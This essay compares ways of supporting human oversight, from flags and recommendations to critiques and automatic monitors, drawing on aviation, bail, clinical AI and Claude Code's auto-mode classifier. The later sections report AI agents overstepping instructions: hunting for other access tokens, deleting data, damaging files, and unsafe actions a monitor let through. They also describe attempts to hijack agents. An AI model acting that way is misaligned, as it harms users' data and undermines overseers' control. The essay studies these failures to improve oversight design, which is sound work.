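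Many pilots don't respond correctly in time even when they are given a command. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed a year of radar data for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They could assess 1,032 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict standard, pilots were following 38% of them correctly after eight seconds, and in 34% of cases the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

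Many of these opposite responses were just late. Most commands told a pilot to level off, often from a fast climb or descent, and an aircraft that was still climbing counted as going the wrong way. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots were correctly following 55% 12 seconds in. Michalski and Drozdowski also used a more lenient method that allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and a realistic time for the aircraft to change speed. By that method, pilots were following 55% of commands at eight seconds, and only 1% of responses were in the opposite direction.

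Pilots did worse with commands to climb or descend, correctly following only 85 of 270 (31%) even by the lenient method. The study did not investigate why, and its timings are approximate because the radar system updated every four seconds. Following the commands seems to help. In close encounters with a climb command, aircraft whose pilots followed it passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 297 feet when pilots did not respond. But those averages come from only 2 and 17 cases.

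Poor wording can also undermine a command. OPSGROUP, which publishes operational information for flight crews, singles out the phrase "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" in older versions of TCAS. Crews were supposed to reduce their vertical speed, but many increased it. The command didn't specify the direction of the change, which is what would have made it useful.

Pilots can set TCAS to give only the general warning, so that it flags a concern without recommending an action. Michalski and Drozdowski found this setting on 0.6% of the airline flights they checked over two weeks, probably by mistake in most cases, and they regard such aircraft as lacking the intended protection. But they did not compare pilots who received commands with pilots who received only warnings, so the case for commands here rests on the shortage of time and the need for coordination. That case also requires a far more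 reliable aid than the icing displays in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment.

The compliance figures show that pilots do not always take the right action within seconds, even when they have a specific instruction, training and a duty to obey. Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly out of concern that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly.

### Who takes the blame

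A recommendation can change a decision without giving the overseer any new information about the case, because it can change who takes the blame for a mistake. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied this among judges in Kentucky, who decide after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. The judges could see a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The algorithm added up points for facts about the defendant and rated the risk as low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24) (Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*).

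In June 2011 a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the way risk was calculated stayed the same. If recommendations affect judges only by informing their predictions, this policy should have made no difference, because the recommendation followed automatically from a risk level that judges could already see. If recommendations also lessen the consequences of mistakes for the judge, judges should have become more lenient with these defendants.

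Albright compared them with high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 50%. Recommendations caused only part of this increase, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The results implied that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

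A second check used defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. A judge could tell without an algorithm that they were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant then commits a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't measure blame directly, and judges may also have treated the recommendation as an official statement of good practice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* also supports the blame explanation. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial changed little, so the extra compliance brought no clear gain in public safety.

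These effects on individual decisions do not necessarily change the whole system much. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms built around risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because a money bail decision does not alone determine whether someone stays in jail.

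Whether more compliance is desirable depends on how good people's overrides are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Protecting people from blame for following the advice could improve decisions there. But the same protection applies when the advice is wrong. Participants in Adam and colleagues' study, for example, followed recommendations from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

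People who override a recommendation may also worry more about being blamed. Some participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' study feared legal consequences if they ignored the AI, and a surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. A developer who approves a deletion after a recorded recommendation to refuse it could expect closer questioning than one who approved it after an ambiguous flag. That might make the developer check more carefully, or refuse every time.

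### Options, directives and alarms in US regulation

American law already distinguishes software that informs a professional's decision from software that directs it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists four conditions for the exemption. Two concern the software's data and rule out, for example, the analysis of medical images. The third is that the software supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations and so does not rely primarily on them.

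The FDA reads "recommendations" in the third condition as options for the professional to consider. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that a list of treatments qualifies, even if the software ranks them, but a directive to use a specific treatment does not. By analogy, an AI monitor that says "Refuse the command and revoke the token" would be giving a directive, while one that ranks several options, such as refusing the command, revoking the token or making a backup first, would not. When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, so the software may name a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

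The exception does not cover urgent decisions. Faruq and Deoras explain that software predicting a patient's risk of future heart problems can qualify for it, but the same software would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours. They attribute this to automation bias, which they say increases when people don't have time to consider other information. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, also counts as a device, even though it may not name a treatment. For alarms, then, the FDA's boundary does not follow the distinction between flags and recommendations.

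The boundary is also imprecise. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved its treatment of time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and that it still did not explain when a decision counts as time-critical.

Device status puts urgent software under the agency's oversight without banning it. This is compatible with the reasoning behind TCAS. TCAS gives pilots a command because they have no time to choose a manoeuvre, which means they also have no time to check whether the command is right. An overseer with seconds to stop an AI agent is in the same position, so a company that wants its monitor to issue commands has to measure the monitor's accuracy before anyone relies on it.

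## The case for commenting on a decision the human has already made

Flags and recommendations reach overseers before they have decided, so both can influence their thinking from the start. A critique comes after the decision. In the deletion example, the developer has to think about the volume before typing "old staging volume, fine to remove", and the monitor learns from the note which belief to check. A developer who refused the command would receive no message.

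*Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes critiquing as support for the user's own decision-making. The user proposes an action, and the system evaluates it, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives. A critique can therefore include a recommendation. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) contrasts critiquing systems with expert systems that present a finished solution. Users of those expert systems have to accept or reject a solution they did not help work out and may not fully understand.

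### Why separate opinions help

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person and a machine each answer it correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 81% of cases, both are wrong in 1%, and they disagree in the other 18%. The machine comments only when their answers differ, and the person is right in half of those cases.

A person who always defers to the machine will be right 90% of the time, as will a person who always keeps their first answer. Someone who reviews the disagreements and resolves three-quarters of them correctly will be right 94.5% of the time. The whole improvement comes from this review, which happens only when the answers differ. If people see the machine's answer first and adopt some of its mistakes, there are fewer disagreements and those mistakes go unreviewed.

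Critique therefore depends on overseers who can reach a sensible answer unaided and tell a good objection from a bad one. It also doesn't help in the 1% of cases where the overseer and the machine are both wrong, and the overseer may take the lack of an objection as confirmation.

### Medical critics since the 1980s

Perry Miller's ATTENDING, a program from the early 1980s, commented on anaesthetists' plans for their patients. Langlotz and Shortliffe (1983) adapted ONCOCIN, which recommended cancer treatments, to critique the doctor's own plan instead, partly because doctors disliked having to override its recommendations.

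Irandoust distinguishes two kinds of critic. A comparative critic works out its own solution and reports how the user's differs. ATTENDING did this by breaking the anaesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals and checking each one. An analytical critic searches the user's solution for known faults without producing its own, so it can work with incomplete knowledge. A spelling checker can find mistakes in a letter without being able to write one, and a monitor could check whether a volume serves production without knowing the best way to fix the agent's credentials.

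When a problem has several good solutions, a comparative critic may warn about a plan merely because it differs from the system's own. Irandoust adds that such critics can lead users to make their work more like the system's, which would undermine the independence that critique is meant to protect.

Both kinds of critic also need some idea of what the user is trying to achieve. *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) describes HyperCritic, a program that commented on how family doctors treated high blood pressure. It took all its information from the doctors' electronic records. Van der Lei argued that anyone who critiques a treatment has to work out what the treating doctor intended, and wanted to find out whether ordinary records contained enough information for this. A monitor that reads "fine to remove" also has to infer the developer's intention if the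 developer doesn't say why.

An early experiment tested critique on a blood bank task, identifying the antibodies in a patient's blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a critiquing system with a group who had no decision support. Across four test cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often (P < 0.000005). This is strong evidence that critique can be better than no help, but the experiment did not compare critique with advice given before the decision.

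### Making people answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied three designs that push people to think before they accept an AI system's suggestion. In one, people made a decision, saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to ask for it. The experiment, which had 199 participants, compared these designs with interfaces that showed a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

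The three designs together reduced over-reliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This supports making people think first, but it is weaker evidence for asking them to commit to an answer, because only one of the three designs requires that. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. A company that used such a design for its permission prompts could expect complaints from developers.

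Mastrianni and colleagues' trauma experiment accidentally came close to testing critique, because participants gave most of their answers before the recommendation appeared. One physician, who valued even wrong advice, described the kind of second look that supporters of critique hope it will prompt. But the advice came too late to prompt a second look when participants had already moved on.

### A critic inside the medical record

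Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, routinely uses an AI critic. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients without a doctor present. The critic, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed it.

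The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button and chose which part of the visit they wanted comments on. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, gave 85 of the responses one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes this to clinicians having to ask for help and interrupt the visit.

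Another weakness of a request button is that people seldom ask for a check on a decision they feel sure about. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose just had a cold. The later, automatic version of AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and prompted Njeri to check his heart. Njeri heard a suspicious sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the child would otherwise have gone home.

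The automatic version, introduced in January 2025, runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications section of the record and moves on. The model receives the record so far and returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

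In an example from OpenAI, a blood test showed anaemia but the clinician had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult pointed out the low haemoglobin and small red cells. It recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for a cause such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, and considering iron tests. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the final record shows no iron test, so the clinician seems to have accepted the objection and followed only part of the advice.

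AI Consult comments on the clinical notes before the clinician has written a diagnosis. Such a comment can influence the diagnosis much as a flag would, so AI Consult is not purely a critique of the final decision.

### When to interrupt, and what silence means

Penda first considered checking the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed this was too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The useful time to check was after clinicians had written down a decision but before they had told the patient. For a developer overseeing an AI agent, the equivalent would be after drafting an approval but before the command runs.

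The critic also has to be fast. When many clinicians used AI Consult at once, its comments arrived late, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

The designers originally planned to show nothing when the model found no problem. But clinicians then waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick. This removed the delay, but clinicians could mistake the tick for approval.

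Korom and colleagues compared the colours with the judgement of independent physicians, who rated the records without seeing AI Consult's output. The table shows how often those physicians found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the last colour the model gave that part. For clinicians without the tool, the researchers used the colour it would have shown.

| Last colour | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
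|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. Physicians found fault with a third of treatments even when the tick was green. Some of these faults may be a matter of opinion, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Still, a clinician who took the green tick as proof of good treatment would often be wrong.

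Critique is also supposed to spare people interruptions when they have decided well. This benefit was limited in the 2025 study because AI Consult initially gave at least one first-pass red alert in about 45% of visits.

### Fewer errors, with coaching

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of its clinicians. The stated total is 39,849 visits, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits, which 108 physicians rated without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

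During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

The results were much weaker in the first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4% and the confidence interval included no effect. At the start, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues who could not see the alerts. That month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending reassessment and oxygen. Red alerts did not appear reliably at the time, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the ones for this infant.

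Penda then fixed technical problems and began coaching. Respected colleagues explained the tool, and managers told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. The reduction in errors reflects the critic, the repairs and the coaching together, so it doesn't show that critique alone would have achieved as much.

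Clinicians also seem to have learned from the comments. The share of visits with a red alert on the first pass fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Because the first pass on a treatment comes before any comment on it, the drop suggests these clinicians were getting more decisions right on their own. Supporters of critique would expect this, since people who have to produce an answer can find out where they went wrong.

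A less favourable explanation is that clinicians learned to write notes that satisfied the model. Managers were tracking red alerts, and a clinician could clear some of them by adding a detail to the record without changing the patient's care. The physician raters also worked only from the records. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the same kind of records, the estimated reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may have been larger because a language model was also guiding the clinicians' documentation. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

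### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients recovered better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

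Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the raw comparison because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the group with the tool.

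The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

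The records did improve. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no significant difference in several more specific measures, including correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons involved too few patients to rule out an improvement, but the results leave it unclear how far the better records reflect better care.

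The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. It began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and in the same network, so some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult before and kept what they had learned. The researchers also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the earlier study had its best results once Penda began coaching.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

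Agweyu and colleagues asked the family physicians to assess 1,000 responses that had produced red alerts, along with what the clinicians did next. The physicians judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

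The physicians considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues do not define "justified", so this low figure may not measure how well clinicians chose when to override the advice. The term cannot simply mean that a clinician followed good advice or rejected bad advice. Clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 768 cases, and the physicians rated only 82 of the 1,000 responses as less than mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians therefore followed sound advice, at least partly, in at least 686 cases. Since the physicians considered only 284 decisions justified, they must have judged at least 402 of those 686 not justified.

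The reviewers may have expected clinicians to follow sound advice completely. If they accepted all 195 cases of full adherence, they accepted only 89 of the other 805, or 11%. That would suggest that clinicians rarely had a good reason to leave out part of the advice. But a reviewer who relies on the record may miss good reasons the clinician never wrote down, such as the patient being unable to afford a test or having already had it elsewhere.

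The figures for outright rejection are easier to interpret. Clinicians ignored the advice entirely in 232 cases. The physicians considered all but 82 of the responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so clinicians must have rejected at least 150 that met that standard. These rejections were not necessarily all mistakes, because advice can be appropriate without being necessary. Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool's recommendations were helpful about half the time, and that the rest were seldom wrong.

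## The case for letting the monitor act and asking the human rarely

Flags, recommendations and critiques all depend on an overseer who reads them. A developer who approves almost every command without reading it will approve the dangerous ones too, so the prompts slow the work and prevent little harm. Supporters of automatic monitors conclude that the monitor should block dangerous actions itself. People would then answer fewer questions and could give more attention to those a monitor can't settle, such as whether they want a database deleted.

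The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from a later release onward.

### How auto mode divides the work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version. The agent can read files freely, and can edit files inside the project without a check because developers can review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one blocks. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable.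 For example, the classifier should block an agent that hits a login error and then starts looking for other access tokens without asking, a case similar to the PocketOS deletion.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the agent handles most false alarms by retrying, without interrupting the user. In Anthropic's tests, the first version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five of every six blocks would be false alarms at those rates. A user prompted about every block might soon stop reading the prompts.

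### One dangerous command among many

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are safe. Anthropic tested whether people stop the dangerous ones by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

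Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to just 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), in which a reviewer who gets tired can do worse with more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

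The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with no data of their own to lose. Someone whose company depends on a database has more reason to read a command that would delete it, and is more likely to recognise the database's name. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped safe commands in this study.

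Developers admit to similar habits in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). These are self-reports, so they don't show how many dangerous commands the developers would have caught.

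Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Of 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 to users who had let the agent act without asking. For people who skip the prompts, the alternative to a classifier that misses some dangers is no review at all.

### Harm in real sessions

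Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had opted in to data use for training. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

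These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is in each mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. For every 10,000 sessions, they would then have flagged about six with serious harm in manual mode and seven in auto mode, which reverses the comparison. The systems might well flag auto mode sessions more often, because the agent works for longer without stopping.

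Users also chose their own mode at the time, and Anthropic advised careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their riskiest work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers leave it running for longer. Some of its evidence comes from tests it commissioned from outside firms. In one, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models account for more of the result than the monitor does. The software developer Simon Willison, writing the day after the announcement, agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and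 he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about attacks.

### Plans and single commands

People seem to look harder at plans than at prompts for single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but only 3% of single-action prompts. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted before the work starts, whereas a prompt for one command arrives in the middle of a task with little context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives reviewers the least.

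This suggests asking people about the plan and leaving the individual steps to the monitor. But nobody randomly assigned users to review plans or single actions, and the two rejection rates may measure different things. People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. A plan also contains more decisions to object to. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, they will object to something in 39% of plans with 16 independent steps, without reading any more carefully. A fair test would put the same dangerous step into plans and single prompts and compare how often people catch it.

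Developers' reasons for stepping in favour asking humans to review plans rather than single commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding that wouldn't be visible in any single command.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

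### Whether fewer questions get better answers

Supporters of automatic monitors expect people to answer more carefully when they are asked fewer questions. In a relevant experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

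One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to people, including all seven oversteps. People blocked 59.6% of the oversteps when they decided on every action, and 53.9% when they decided on only those ten. Yan didn't test whether this difference was due to chance, but the results give no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. The study took about 11 minutes on average, so participants may not have had time to tire.

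The model picked out every overstep, but people approved 46% of them. If it had blocked all ten actions itself, it would have stopped every overstep, but also 3 of the 11 actions the task required.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The share of oversteps they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided every action. Users may therefore be bad at deciding in advance which questions need their attention.

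People in all three groups still stopped far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas coding prompts often show only a command. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. The studies' tasks and participants differed too much to attribute the gap to wording alone, but the results show that people don't always approve nearly everything.

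### Requests with unclear limits

The testers in Anthropic's study saw a clearly dangerous command, but in other cases the danger depends on what the user meant. For example, "Cancel my old jobs" is harmless unless the agent cancels the wrong jobs, such as a colleague's.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a stress test built from requests of this kind. Its 128 scenarios involve deleting code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing stored files. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, used it to test auto mode as it worked in April 2026, when it was still a research preview, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

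| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allowed without consulting the classifier. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They used invented tasks and ran each request once. Another model judged whether each action was safe, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions that both judged. The study did not compare the classifier with a human reviewer, so people might have done no better. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

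The failures match Anthropic's account of the first version. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. The user knows what "my old jobs" meant, so this looks like the kind of question to put to a human. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Ji and colleagues suggest that a monitor could ask for confirmation of high-risk actions instead of refusing them.

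But auto mode asks the user after repeated blocks, and the classifier never blocks an action it wrongly treats as authorised. The user therefore isn't asked about the cases where their knowledge would help most. To catch those cases, a monitor would have to ask whenever it was unclear whether the user had given permission, which would bring back some of the prompts that auto mode was meant to remove.

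### Changing the overseer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts, but would change the work to suit the overseer. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skills people need to supervise them.

Asking people rarely could add to this problem. A developer who has left an agent alone for two hours has to work out what it has been doing before answering the question the monitor couldn't settle. In auto mode, the question comes after the monitor has blocked several actions, so it may well be hard.

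Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. Overseers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related changes in a finished batch. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people practise the task without AI. They could also give the power of approval to someone who, unlike a developer with a deadline, doesn't benefit from the work going ahead.

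Another proposal, from Mitchell and colleagues, is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. A missed error would trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic ran a similar test with the dangerous command in its study, but took the low catch rate as a reason to rely less on manual approval.

Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. The two sides disagree mainly over whether better-designed work would let people keep supervising agents well. Mitchell and colleagues base their case on earlier research and have not tested their proposals together, so they have no catch rate to compare with the classifier's 89%. Some of their proposals also need an employer, since a developer working alone has nobody to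 rotate with.

Their concern about skills is harder to dismiss. Anthropic measured single sessions, which can't show whether developers who have used auto mode for a year would still recognise a dangerous command when the monitor finally sent them one to review.

### A block that delayed treatment

Hospitals tested blocks of this kind long before AI agents existed. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran the warfarin trial that Roshanov and colleagues describe. The alert they tested sharply reduced orders for a dangerous drug combination but delayed treatment for four patients. Penn Medicine calls it a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get past it with some effort.

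Strom considered this combination one of the very few drug interactions that had been shown to matter, which made it a good candidate for a block. Even so, about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. In the trial, the alert appeared 194 times. Two patients had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, which is about one delay for every 49 alerts. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

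None of the four patients came to harm, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. The board had originally rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously beneficial that it would be unethical to give a control group only the usual phone call from a pharmacist.

Such problems may be uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported better prescribing. The review mentions the delays in Strom's trial and one other bad result, a rise in surgical infections after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses. Each alert pushed clinicians towards a sensible general rule, and researchers who measured only compliance would have missed the harm.

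A wrong block usually does less harm in coding than in patient care, because a coding agent can try something else. But some software work is urgent. In the AmPermBench scenarios, auto mode wrongly blocked 13 of 40 safe attempts to restart services, some of which were repeated attempts at the same restart. If customers depend on the service, they have to wait while the agent looks for another way. The fallback to a human after three blocks would shorten the wait only if someone is there to answer, and people use auto mode partly so they can leave the agent alone.

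## What repeated warnings do to attention

Supporters of automatic monitors think people stop reading prompts because they receive too many. The real cause could instead be false alarms, since people who receive many prompts usually receive many needless ones, or it could be the wording. A designer who blames volume would make the monitor send fewer prompts, one who blames false alarms would make it more accurate, and one who blames the wording would rewrite the prompts without reducing their number.

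### How often clinicians override alerts

The 49% to 96% range that Ancker and colleagues quote for override rates comes from a 2006 review. Later figures for drug-allergy alerts are mostly in the upper part of that range. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviews 69 articles on these alerts. In one study it cites, the override rate at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In a smaller study it cites, the rate rose from 69% in 2001 to 81% in 2006.

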